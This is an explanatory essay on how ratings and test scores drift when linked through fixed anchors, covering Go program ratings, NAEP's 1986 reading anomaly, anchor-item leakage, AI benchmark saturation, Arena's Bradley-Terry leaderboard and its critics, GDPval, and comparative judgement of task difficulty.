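Such ratings have to be calculated through a chain of intermediate programs, and they can become inconsistent over time even when the fixed opponent's rating doesn't change. In January 2021, Rémi Coulom entered a version of the Go program CrazyStone that used the same neural network and hardware as one from about three years earlier, and he expected it to be at least as strong. Yamashita (2021), in *CGOS source on github*, posted ratings of 4,065 for the old version and 3,618 for the new one. GNU Go's rating had stayed at 1,800 throughout.

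Coulom suspected that the scale had lost the programs that connected GNU Go to the neural networks. These older programs used to beat GNU Go easily and lose easily to the networks, which let the networks' ratings rise far above GNU Go's, but most of them had since left the server. To link the two periods, Yamashita tried treating the two CrazyStones as one program. Their joint rating was 3,778, but the other old programs' ratings barely moved, and Coulom judged that the repair had fixed nothing.

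The chain also depends on rating gaps adding up. If B is 400 points above A, and C is 400 above B, then C should beat A as often as an 800-point favourite would. Go programs often break this rule. David Wu, another participant in the discussion, explained that some neural networks misjudge ladders, which are long chases across the board, and so lose to opponents they should beat. A program's rating then depends on which opponents are connected. Brian Lee gave the extreme example of a rock-paper-scissors server where one program always plays rock, one always plays paper and two always play scissors. The rock program gets the highest rating because it has two opponents it can beat, and it would lose that lead if one of them left.

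Yamashita, who maintains CGOS, later fixed the rating of a second program, a version of Leela Zero much nearer the top. Its rating on the live table rose from 3,102 to 3,670 to match a separate calculation from the server's past games. Yamashita explained that the live table had been compressing the top ratings as stronger programs arrived. Strong newcomers now have an opponent that can sometimes beat them, so their scores against it help measure their strength again. But the 3,670 figure came from the old chain of results, so the anchor includes any error in that chain. The server will need a third fixed program once newcomers beat this one nearly every time as well.

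## Reused questions in school tests

Agencies that track school standards give the same questions to successive groups of pupils and compare their answers. The questions serve as the fixed reference because the pupils change, unlike a chess program, which can stay unchanged on a rating list for decades. The comparison works only if the reused questions stay equally hard. In 1986, small changes to the main American reading test were enough to alter how hard its reused questions were.

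### The 1986 reading results

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests large national samples of American pupils. Its 1986 results suggested that 17-year-olds' reading had fallen since 1984 by about as much as pupils normally gain in two years of school. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, writes that 9-year-olds' results also fell, but by less, and that 13-year-olds did slightly better.

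NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, called the drops "unbelievable". *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that scores in other subjects looked normal, and that neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar fall in reading. NAEP's staff considered whether the space shuttle Challenger's explosion, on a testing day, had upset the pupils.

Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* that pupils took the test 22 days earlier than in 1984 and answered more questions about their backgrounds. Reading questions also appeared at different places in the booklets and next to different questions. A question's position can matter even if its wording stays the same, because pupils may reach a late question tired or short of time.

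*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control, but could not estimate from existing data how much the changes to the test had affected scores. Pupils had taken the old version in 1984 and the new one in 1986, so the lower scores in 1986 could have come from a harder test or from weaker readers.

Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick, who worked on that investigation, got the missing data in 1988, when NAEP gave both versions to samples of pupils. These invented scores show how the comparison works.

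| Version of the test | 1984 | 1986 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 version | 290 | not given | 290 |
| 1986 version | not given | 278 | 281 |

The two samples in 1988 read equally well, so the 9-point gap between them must come from the test. Adding 9 points to the 1986 score gives 287, roughly what pupils would have scored that year on the older version. Of the apparent 12-point drop, 9 points come from the changed format and 3 from a real decline.

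The real results followed a similar pattern. According to Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) concluded in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* that reading had declined slightly at all three ages by 1986 and was back at its 1984 level by 1988. They attributed the large drop in the 1986 results mainly to pupils meeting the old questions in a new context, but admitted that they did not fully understand the results. NAEP left 1986 out of its reading trend.

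Jeanne Chall, a Harvard reading specialist on a government review panel, thought the decline was real. She blamed schools for moving away from phonics, which teaches children to read by the sounds of letters. Haertel, who chaired the panel, replied that curricula do not change that fast. The recovery in 1988 also counts against Chall's explanation, because schools would have had to change their teaching back within two years.

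Beaton and Zwick's report concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also advised NAEP to count a new question towards long-range trends only after using it in two consecutive assessments.

NAEP has since run two tests. The main one changes with the curriculum, while the long-term trend test keeps its old questions and procedures as far as possible. K-12 Dive (2026) compares the trend test's 2025 results with those of more than five decades ago. When NAEP had to update the trend test in 2004, it gave the old and new versions at the same time. It had just dropped science from the test, but it kept science questions in the old-style booklets so that the reading and mathematics questions would appear alongside the same questions as before. Scores on the two versions differed by only a few points.

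A test that never changes can become outdated. NAEP's first list of mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds included "slide rule computation", and the board that oversees NAEP stopped the long-term science series because so much of its content was out of date. In *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, Kolen suggests either updating the trend test gradually or giving overlapping old and new assessments whenever the main test changes.

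### Linking two versions

Most testers can't reuse a whole test, because teachers and pupils would learn the questions. Instead, they repeat a block of questions, called anchor tasks, from the old version in the new one and write new questions for the rest. Suppose the two versions share five anchor tasks. The testers estimate each task's difficulty with the logistic equation, and they set the zero of each version's scale at the average ability of the pupils who took that version.

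| Anchor task | Difficulty, old version | Difficulty, new version | Shift | Shift if C leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | −1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| E | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The same five questions look 0.5 easier in the new version. If the questions have not changed, the new pupils must be 0.5 more able on average. The testers therefore add 0.5 to every ability and difficulty from the new version to put them on the old scale. The difficulty of a new question might move from 1.0 to 1.5, although no pupil in the old group saw that question.

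Now suppose the answer to task C leaks before the second test, raising an average new-group pupil's chance of getting it right from 60% to 92%. The estimated difficulty of C falls from −0.4 to −2.4, and its shift rises to 2.5. The average shift becomes 0.9, so every pupil in the new group gains an extra 0.4, including those who never saw the leaked answer. The group's apparent progress nearly doubles. With 50 anchors, the same leak would have moved the scale by only 0.04.

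Florida's school tests had a similar problem, though no leak was proven. The share of third-graders rated proficient in reading jumped from 67% in 2005 to 75% in 2006, then fell to 69%. Geisinger, Foley and colleagues (2007), in *Report on the 2006 and 2007 Florida Comprehensive Assessment Test Grade 3*, found that the 2006 anchors appeared an average of 19 places earlier in the test than when last used, compared with about 5 places in 2007. The further forward an anchor had moved, the more pupils tended to answer it correctly. This made the anchors look easier, and linking turned the difference into higher scores for everyone.

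Geisinger and colleagues considered this by far the most likely explanation, though they could not rule out chance or some real improvement. They advised the state not to rescore the test, because no formula could correct for the anchors' new positions.

### Finding questions that have drifted

Testers look first for anchors whose difficulty has shifted by an unusual amount. In the example, the median shift after the leak is 0.6. C's shift differs from it by 1.9, while the others differ by at most 0.2. Testers often divide such distances by the spread of the middle half of the shifts, because an extreme anchor hardly affects that spread. They can also recalculate the link, leaving out one anchor at a time. Without C, the average shift returns to 0.5.

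They then compare pupils of equal ability. If pupils with the same score on all the other questions do much better on C in the second year, C has probably changed. Testers call this differential item functioning. A leak may also lower a question's discrimination, because a memorised answer helps weak pupils at least as much as strong ones.

These checks find a change but not its cause. Kolen describes a question about acid rain that NAEP used in science tests between 1978 and 1988. It became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news. Learning about acid rain didn't make pupils better at science generally, so keeping the question as an anchor would have exaggerated their progress. But if schools had started to teach all of science better, removing the questions on which pupils improved most would have hidden real progress.

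Testers can keep a suspect question in use. In 1994 NAEP found that 3 of the 195 reading questions in its trend test were behaving differently from before, so it estimated their difficulties afresh, as if they were new questions. They could still help measure pupils' reading that year, but they no longer helped link that year's results to earlier years.

None of these checks works if all the anchors drift by the same amount. Suppose all five answers leak and each anchor becomes 2 units easier. The shifts are now 2.6, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 and 2.4, which agree with one another as well as they did before the leak. The testers would report a gain of 2.5 instead of 0.5. As with a uniform shift in chess ratings, detecting the drift requires other evidence.

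Testers can avoid relying on anchors by giving the two versions to random samples of the same population and matching the results. NAEP's technical note *Context Effects* recommends this method over anchors whenever such samples are available, because it does not depend on any question staying equally difficult. NAEP also keeps its questions in fixed blocks because it assumes that a difficulty estimate holds only for the context in which pupils saw the question.

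### Errors along a chain of versions

Even sound anchors give slightly different shifts, so each link has some random error. Without the leak, the shifts in the example have a standard deviation of 0.1, so their average has a standard error of about 0.045.

The error can be much larger in practice. Geisinger and colleagues simulated Florida's procedure 100 times, assuming that the share of proficient pupils really rose by 2 percentage points. The estimated rise had a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and in 28 of the 100 runs the share appeared to fall. Only about 5% of Florida's pupils answered the anchor questions, so the reviewers recommended giving them to more pupils.

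If testers link each version only to the one before, errors accumulate. Independent random errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of links. An error of 0.045 per link becomes 0.18 after 16 links. Errors in the same direction add up in full. If one anchor in 50 leaks each time, as in the example, the scale moves by 0.04 per link and by 0.64 after 16 links, which is more than the pupils' real progress from one version to the next.

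Small permitted changes can add up too. Geisinger and colleagues mention a state that lets an anchor move at most 10 places between versions, which would allow it to move 30 places in three years.

Testers can catch some of these errors by linking each new version to an older one, for example from five years ago, as well as to last year's, and checking whether the two links give consistent results. Australia's national tests share questions across school grades as well as across years, and the *2016 NAPLAN technical report* compares the two sets of links.

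Errors in the size of the unit are worse, because they compound with each link. If each link shrinks measured differences by 5%, a real difference of 1 unit appears as 0.44 after 16 links. If each link enlarges them by 5%, the same difference appears as about 2.2.

A scale that covers a wide range of ability is especially vulnerable to this. No question suits both weak 9-year-olds and strong 17-year-olds, so testers have to link the two ends with questions of intermediate difficulty. Guessing can make the unit shrink along the way. Suppose that, without guessing, pupils would answer an easy question correctly 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. These questions are 4.4 units apart. If each has four options and pupils who don't know the answer guess, the success rates become 92.5% and 32.5%. Testers who ignored guessing would put the questions only 3.2 units apart. Many testing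 programmes therefore add a guessing term to the equation, but they then have to estimate its size.

NAEP reports its long-term results for ages 9, 13 and 17 on one scale from 0 to 500, but Haertel warns that comparisons between the ages may not be meaningful.

Two tests can also diverge after testers have correctly matched their zero and unit, because this does not make them measure the same thing. *NAEP Trends* (Beaton and Chromy, 2010) put NAEP's main and long-term mathematics tests on one scale by matching their 1990 averages and the spread of their scores. At elementary level, the main test then showed gains of 1.48 points a year and the long-term test 0.78, rates that would put them 7 points apart after ten years. The tests differed in content, and one sampled fourth-graders while the other sampled 9-year-olds.

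### AI tasks as anchors

Evaluators who reuse tasks to compare AI models face the same problems, and leakage is probably the most serious. Pupils who have seen the answers leave school within a few years, but a task posted online with its solution can enter the training data of every later model. Older models don't benefit from the leak, so the newer models' higher scores can look like real progress.

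Evaluators can test for leakage by writing fresh tasks that resemble the published ones. Suppose an old model succeeds at 40% of both sets, while a new model succeeds at 80% of the published tasks and 60% of the fresh ones. The new model has improved, but leakage probably explains part of its score on the published tasks. The comparison depends on how well the two sets match, because the fresh tasks may be harder in some way that affects only the stronger model.

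Broken tasks cause a different kind of drift. If a faulty checking program rejects correct answers, every model fails and the task looks very hard. Once someone repairs the program, the same models may succeed 70% of the time. A task can also become harder without anyone editing it, for instance when a website it depends on changes its layout. Evaluators should repair faulty tasks but treat each repaired task as a new one. They should drop it from the link, as NAEP did with its three reading questions, and run the older models on it again.

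Changes in tools or token budgets are the closest parallel to 1986. A token budget limits how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model may read and write on a task. A model with a better search tool or ten times the budget will succeed more often, even though the tasks are worded the same.

Beaton and Zwick's method also works for AI evaluations. Suppose an old model succeeds at 40% of tasks with the old tools, and a new model succeeds at 75% with new tools. The evaluators rerun the old model with the new tools, and it succeeds at 55%. On the logistic scale, the total gain is 1.5 units, of which 0.6 comes from the tools and 0.9 from the model. They should also run the new model with the old tools, because the new tools may help it more than they helped the old model.

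### Saturated tasks

Anchor tasks eventually become too easy. When nearly all the models tested succeed at a task, it is saturated and hardly helps to tell them apart.

On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, the information that one attempt at a task gives about a model's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is also the steepness of the curve at that point. If the model's ability rises by 0.1, a 50% success rate rises to 52.5%, but a 99% success rate rises only to 99.1%.

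The standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The table shows how many tasks of each kind an evaluator would need for a standard error of 0.2.

| Chance of success | Information per task | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | about 156 |
| 90% | 0.09 | about 278 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | about 526 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | about 2,525 |

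A task that a model passes 99% of the time provides about a twenty-fifth as much information as one it passes 50% of the time. A task it passes only 1% of the time provides equally little, because the formula gives the same result for 1% as for 99%.

Faulty tasks also distort ability estimates more when a model succeeds at nearly every task. On a test of 100 tasks of equal difficulty, a model that fails one task has an estimated ability 4.6 units above the tasks' difficulty, and a model that fails two is 3.9 units above it. One broken checker can therefore lower a model's estimate by 0.7 units, more than the pupils in the linking example gained between versions. If a model succeeds at every task, the equation gives no finite estimate, just as a perfect score against GNU Go gave no definite rating.

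### What an anchor set needs

A task is reasonably informative while models succeed at it between 10% and 90% of the time, which covers 4.4 units of ability. It stays useful for about nine generations of models if each generation improves by 0.5 units, but for only about two if each improves by 2 units. An anchor set therefore needs tasks that vary widely in difficulty, including some that today's best models almost always fail. If all the tasks are moderately difficult, they will saturate together, and evaluators such as METR have to keep adding longer tasks as models improve.

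The anchors also have to stay secret, which gets harder with every use. Geisinger and colleagues suggest retiring school anchors after three uses. They also warn against always putting them in the same place, because teachers would soon notice. With AI models, evaluators usually send each task to the developer's servers, so secrecy depends partly on the developer agreeing not to train on it. Replacements must be ready before an anchor is retired. Under Beaton and Zwick's rule, a new task would have to appear in two successive versions before it counted towards the trend.

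Neighbouring generations of models need to overlap in what they can do. If an old model has an ability of 0 and a new one an ability of 3, the old model succeeds 18% of the time on a task halfway between them and the new one 82%, so the task helps to place both. If the new model's ability is 6, the rates on a halfway task are 5% and 95%, and the link is much weaker. Evaluators can then link the two through a model of intermediate ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index and other measures that combine many benchmarks also depend on this overlap.

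AI evaluators can also link two tests without reusing any tasks, by running several old models alongside new ones on the new test, with the same tools and budgets. School testers can't do this, because the children who were 9 in 1984 can't take today's reading test as 9-year-olds. If the tasks are newly written, they can't have been in the training data of either the old or the current models. Companies withdraw old models from their servers, so models with publicly available weights are safer for this purpose. The old models must still succeed at some of the new tasks, since a score of zero is as uninformative as a perfect one.

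## Arena ratings of AI models from pairwise votes

Arena opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS, and later became a company called LMArena, now Arena. Its voters write their own questions, so it has no anchor tasks like the questions school testers can repeat from one year to the next. Instead, the site holds the rating of one old model fixed.

### From votes to ratings

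A voter types a request and gets answers from two anonymous models. The site names the models only after the voter has picked the better answer, as Arena's *How It Works* explains. Voters can also declare a tie or mark both answers as bad. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only blind votes affect the ratings, so votes don't count when the user chose the models by name. A vote records which answer someone preferred, and nobody checks whether that answer was correct.

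At first Arena updated its ratings after every vote, as chess officials do after games. In December 2023 it switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which fits every rating to all the votes at once. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* gives two reasons for the switch. Chess federations need a method that works game by game, but Arena has all its votes in one place. Chess players also improve, so their recent games should count for more, whereas an AI model with fixed weights does not improve between contests.

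For such models, updating ratings after each vote only adds noise. Suppose two models start at 1,000, K is 20, and each wins one vote against the other. Whichever wins the second vote finishes about 1 point ahead, although the order of the votes is irrelevant. LMSYS had been handling this by shuffling the votes 1,000 times and recalculating the ratings. The Bradley-Terry fit gave very similar ratings, with error margins that better reflected how many votes each model had.

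Because the new method assumes that competitors never change, LMSYS stopped pooling votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The March 2023 version scored 1,201 and its June replacement scored 1,152, so voters would be expected to prefer the older one about 57% of the time. But the older version had left the site in June, so different voters had judged it, and none had compared it with models added later. LMSYS put it back online, and it was still doing well after 1,000 new votes, which suggests that voters did prefer it.

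The fit determines only the differences between models' ratings, so Arena sets the scale by fixing one model's rating. It once set LLaMA-13B, an early Meta model, at 800. In July 2025 it used Mixtral 8x7B, an older Mistral model, fixed at 1,114 (LMArena, 2025). If that value still holds, Gemini 4 Carbon, which led the list on 22 November 2026 with 1,527, should win about 11 votes against Mixtral for every one it loses.

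The same votes produce quite different ratings without the anchor. LMArena's public ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, comes with an example that sets no anchor and gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a rating of 1,124. That is only 10 points above Mixtral's fixed value, but the two numbers can't be compared because they have different zeros. But within the example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 63-point lead over the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash means that Pro should win about 59% of their votes.

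The example also shows that a single rank can mean little. OpenAI's o3 is fourth, at 1,079, with a 95% interval from 1,073 to 1,086. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, which gives the best and worst places that the models' intervals allow. For o3 it would run from second to at least ninth. With its 7-point lead in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon should win only 51 of every 100 votes against the second model.

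### Whether old models must fall

In May 2026, *Arena AI Model ELO History* (mayerwin, 2026) charted changes in Arena's ratings, and readers of the technology forum Hacker News argued about the slow declines it showed. One reader, underyx, said the ratings fell because stronger new models make all the earlier ones lose more often. Another, TekMol, replied that ratings don't work that way.

Older models' ratings need not fall, even though the models lose more often. For example, if model A is anchored at 1,000 and model B wins 64 of every 100 votes against it, B's rating is 1,100. A stronger model, C, then arrives with a true rating of 1,300.

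| Contest | Rating gap | Votes out of 100 for the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 100 | 64 |
| C against B | 200 | 76 |
| C against A | 300 | 85 |

B used to win 64% of its votes. If it now meets A and C equally often, it wins 44%. B's fitted rating stays at 1,100 because a model with that rating should lose 76% of its votes against C, which is rated 1,300. With Elo updates after each vote, B would have lost some points while C was still underrated, as chess players do when they face improving juniors.

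The result depends on the anchor. Suppose Arena set the average rating to 1,000 instead of fixing one model's rating. A and B would start at 950 and 1,050, then drop to 867 and 967 once C joined, although neither had changed. A third reader in the thread similarly pointed out that old models' ratings fall if the site keeps replacing its anchor with a better model. Both sides of the argument therefore had a point, but about different scales. With Mixtral held at 1,114, the arrival of strong new models alone should not lower an old model's rating, which fits the apparently steady rating of Claude Opus 4.6 during 2026.

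### Why unchanged models still move

The three ratings in the table reproduce every result exactly, which rarely happens with real votes. Suppose C still beats B in 76 of 100 votes but beats A in only 64, perhaps because C is good at exactly the things B used to win on. No three ratings can now reproduce all the results, and with equal numbers of votes for each pair, the best fit puts C at about 1,167 and B at about 1,039. B loses 61 points even though its results against A have not changed. If C had instead done unusually badly against B, B's rating would have risen.

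The ratings then also depend on how often the site pairs each model with each of the others. If B and C meet ten times as often as the other pairs, the fit matches their results more closely and B's rating drops to about 1,013. In the consistent example, extra contests between B and C would make the ratings more precise without pushing them up or down.

A change in what people ask has a similar effect. If B wins 64% of votes against A on everyday questions but only 50% on programming, and programming grows from nothing to half of all requests, B wins 57% overall and falls to about 1,049. Singh, Nan and colleagues, whose critique of the site is discussed below, found that the share of Arena requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024.

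On 27 May 2025 Arena also launched a new interface that lets voters continue the conversation after voting. Two new models then take over, and both receive the previous winner's answer as part of the conversation, so each is usually continuing from another model's answer. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds. When Arena included them, scores fell for every Gemini model, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and rose for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

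Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance dropped much less in the second round when the previous winner was another Gemini model. This suggests that the borrowed context caused at least part of the drop, much as in the 1986 reading test. LMArena could isolate the effect by recalculating the scores from first-round votes alone.

Models that leave the site can also distort the ratings. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, with the votes shifting from the first kind to the second. Model B beat model D in 90% of votes on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When D left halfway through, the ratings included B's early wins over D but not the losses that would have followed, so B ranked higher and D lower than if D had stayed. These win rates are extreme, but models often drop out of voting. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in votes, while Arena officially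 listed 47 as retired.

This also affects comparisons over long periods. Arena's published rating history shows the average of the top five models rising from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. A gap of 500 points means that a recent leader should win about 95% of votes against an early one. Few voters can have compared such a pair directly, so the prediction depends on votes that link them through models in between, as the ratings of Go programs did. Without any votes linking the early models to the later ones, the gap would be undefined.

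### Changing the formula

In August 2024 Arena began to publish ratings that adjust for style. LMSYS (2024) measured the length of each answer and counted its headings, bold phrases and lists, then estimated how much each of these sways voters. Suppose one model wins 60% of its votes against another, a rating gap of 70 points, and its longer answers account for half of that gap. The adjusted gap is about 35 points, and the model should win 55% of votes if both write in the same style.

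On difficult requests, the adjustment brought Claude 3.5 Sonnet level with the leading version of ChatGPT and moved Meta's Llama 3.1 405B up to third, although the models themselves had not changed. Whether the new order is better depends on the purpose, because a person choosing a chatbot may want headings and lists. It is important to use either adjusted or unadjusted figures throughout when following a rating across 2024.

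Ties are another weak point. Arena's original Bradley-Terry fit counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, so two models that always tie get the same ratings as two that each win half their contests outright, even though voters can tell the answers apart in the second case. Ties have made up more than a third of the site's votes, so this discards a lot of information. An older statistical model, Rao-Kupper, assumes that voters declare a tie when the difference they perceive between the answers falls below a threshold, which lets it predict ties as well as wins.

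*Polyrating* (2024), a system from researchers at ETH Zurich, estimates voters' biases together with the models' strengths and puts different kinds of task on a common scale. With separate Bradley-Terry fits, each kind of task has its own zero, so a 1,300 in programming can't be compared with a 1,300 in creative writing. *Polyrating* also uses scores from existing benchmarks, which cuts the cost of human votes by up to 41% for a new model and 77% for a new task. However, the rating of a model with few votes then depends partly on how well those benchmarks predict what people like.

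Arena still uses Bradley-Terry, but LMArena says its software now gives extra weight to models with few contests so that the most frequently shown models don't dominate the fit. Such weights can change the ratings whenever the votes don't fit a single scale, as in the example of B and C.

### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Companies can also raise a rating by choosing which model to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about 2 million Arena contests from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the paper acknowledges this.

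Singh and colleagues found that Arena let some companies test several versions of a model under code names and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions leading up to the release of Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. No academic laboratory tested any this way, and the researchers suspect that only certain companies knew it was allowed.

To estimate what a company gains by entering only the best of several versions, the paper simulated versions of a model with an average rating of 1,200 and recorded the best score. It reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. In another simulation, a company with weaker models overtook a stronger rival by entering the best of several while the rival entered only one.

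In a test on the live Arena site, two identical copies of Cohere's small Aya Vision 8B model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

The identical copies show how much a company can gain by luck alone. Each score had a margin of roughly 21 points, or a standard error of about 11. The best of 10 identical copies would therefore score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22. Gains of 50 or 100 points require versions that voters really like to different degrees. Most of the winner's lead then reflects voters' preferences, which are what Arena measures, though rivals who could enter only one version still had a worse chance. The part of the lead due to luck should shrink as new votes come in after release.

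Arena replied that any developer was welcome to submit more models, and that it is not unfair for one company to test more than another. In its *FAQ*, Arena now argues that AI companies always test many versions in private and that it opens this process to the public. This answers the criticism about secrecy better than the one about selective results, because Arena still adds a code-named model to the public list only if the company decides to release it.

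Singh and colleagues were also concerned about what companies learn from the votes. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% combined. The requests are partly predictable, since 7.3% of the December 2024 requests reappeared word for word in January.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports training a small model three times, on mixtures in which Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the data. On 500 requests taken from Arena, the three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The difference between the first and last is equivalent to about 200 rating points. The gain did not carry over to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where the versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The size of the effect on real Arena ratings is uncertain because GPT-4o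 judged the comparisons in place of human voters. Still, the experiment gives a good reason not to treat a rise on Arena as a rise in general ability.

Llama 4 had already made many people distrust the leaderboard. The software developer Simon Willison recounts that the version ranked near the top was not the one Meta released. Under a policy updated in April 2026, Arena (2026) allows a score for an unreleased model only if its developer publicly promises to make it available within two weeks. If the developer misses the deadline, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

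### GDPval and a human opponent

Even a perfectly steady Arena rating would not show whether a model's work is good enough to replace a professional's. GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, directly compares models' work with professionals' work. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs and completed them, producing documents such as legal briefs and engineering plans. Other experts in the same occupation then compare a model's version with the professional's, without knowing which is which, and judge the model's to be better, worse or about as good.

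At launch, experts rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest share of any model tested. OpenAI reported 70.9% for its GPT-5.2 that December. New models can't alter these figures, because every model is compared with the same human work. The figures count ties in full, so a model that tied every comparison would score 100% without ever beating the professional.

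A fixed opponent also stops being useful when models nearly always match or beat it. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, avoids this with an Elo version called GDPval-AA, which uses the 220 tasks OpenAI made public. An AI judge compares two models' work on the same task, and the company turns the results into ratings. When it introduced the measure around the start of 2026, it anchored the scale by giving GPT-5.1, with extended reasoning switched off, a rating of 1,000. Anthropic reported soon afterwards that Claude Opus 4.6 was about 144 points ahead of GPT-5.2, which means the judge should prefer Opus 4.6's work about 70% of the time.

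GDPval-AA can keep distinguishing between models long after they have all overtaken the professionals, but its ratings no longer show which score matches the professionals' level. Artificial Analysis could fix this by entering the professionals' work as a competitor, provided that the AI judge compares human and AI work as the experts do. Switching to a new judge could also change the ratings, because it might prefer different answers, and holding GPT-5.1 at 1,000 would not correct for that. Both judges would need to grade the same pairs before the company could compare ratings from before and after the switch.

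## Ranking tasks by which is harder

Evaluators can ask judges which of two tasks is harder, much as Arena asks voters to compare two models' answers to one request and software teams compare user stories to size them. With enough judgements, evaluators can build a difficulty scale for tasks that nobody has attempted yet.

### From judgements to distances

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the theory in 1927 and called it the law of comparative judgement. It suits qualities that have no physical unit, such as the strength of an attitude. Thurstone assumed that an object makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it, and that these impressions form a bell curve around an average. If two tasks are almost equally hard, their curves overlap and judges often disagree about which is harder, but nearly everyone agrees when one is far harder. The share of judges who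 pick one task as harder therefore shows how far apart the two are.

Thurstone converted shares into distances with the normal distribution. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve, which has nearly the same shape, and the distance becomes the logarithm of the odds:

distance = ln(share / (1 − share))

Suppose 100 judges compare four programming tasks. Task A is to correct a spelling mistake on a web page, B is to sort a list, C is to find a memory leak, and D is to write a compiler.

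| Pair | Judges who call the second task harder | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 73 | 1.0 |
| B and C | 60 | 0.4 |
| C and D | 88 | 2.0 |

If we set A to 0, then B is at 1.0, C at 1.4 and D at 3.4. These values also predict the results for pairs that nobody has compared. About 80 of 100 judges should call C harder than A, 92 should call D harder than B, and 97 should call D harder than A. If the judges then compare A and C and only 60 pick C, no set of values can match every result exactly, as with inconsistent Arena votes. The Bradley-Terry fit then gives the values at which each task's predicted number of "harder" verdicts equals its actual number.

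This scale measures the distance between tasks by how often judges disagree, so it depends on the judges as well as the tasks. If more careful judges picked B over A 88 times instead of 73, the distance would double to 2.0, although neither task had changed. If all 100 picked B, the distance would be infinite, and the software would need a penalty on extreme values to keep it finite.

### Ofqual's mathematics questions

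Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, has used the method on questions for the mathematics GCSE, an exam taken at about 16. Several exam boards write their own papers, and Ofqual wants them to be comparably hard. Ofqual's *GCSE Maths Sample Assessment Materials* (2015) describes a round of 18,500 judgements, at 500 per judge (so 37 judges), and a later round of 3,420, at 180 per judge (so 19 judges). Each question appeared in at least 24 comparisons in the first round and at least 51 in the second, and a Bradley-Terry fit converted the results into expected difficulties.

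Ofqual repeated the exercise on the papers that pupils sat in the summer of 2017. MEI (2021), a mathematics education charity, later hired judges from that study, most of them doctoral students in mathematics, and told them to choose the more difficult of two questions shown side by side. People who find every question easy may not notice what makes one hard for a 16-year-old. In a similar exercise for science, Ofqual's *GCSE science an evaluation of the expected difficulty of items* (2017) adjusted the estimates for "subtle, unconscious but systematic biases" in the experts' judgements.

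Judged difficulty matches pupils' results only moderately well. *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining* compares it with the average share of marks that pupils earned on each question of six GCSE mathematics papers. The correlations ran from −0.26 to −0.57, where −1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none. On one of the best-predicted papers, the questions' average marks had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, which fell to 24 after allowing for judged difficulty. On the worst-predicted paper, it fell only from 20.9 points to 20.6. Judgements of this quality can help to compare whole papers, because errors on single questions partly cancel, but they are a poor guide to the difficulty of any one question.

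### Language models as judges

Human judges are slow, and few can assess problems at the limit of human knowledge. In *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2025) therefore used language models as the judges. They showed OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro two problems at a time and told them to pick the harder one without solving either. The method needs no answer key, so evaluators could in principle apply it to problems that nobody can solve.

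The largest test used 1,876 algebra problems from Omni-Math, a collection of competition mathematics. Comparing every pair would have taken 1,758,750 judgements. Trials with a smaller model suggested that 36 comparisons per problem would give nearly the same scores as 200, which cut the total to 33,768. The resulting difficulties had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the collection's human labels. However, those labels came from experts' ratings of mathematics competitions, and GPT-4o filled in the missing ratings, so part of the agreement is between one language model and another.

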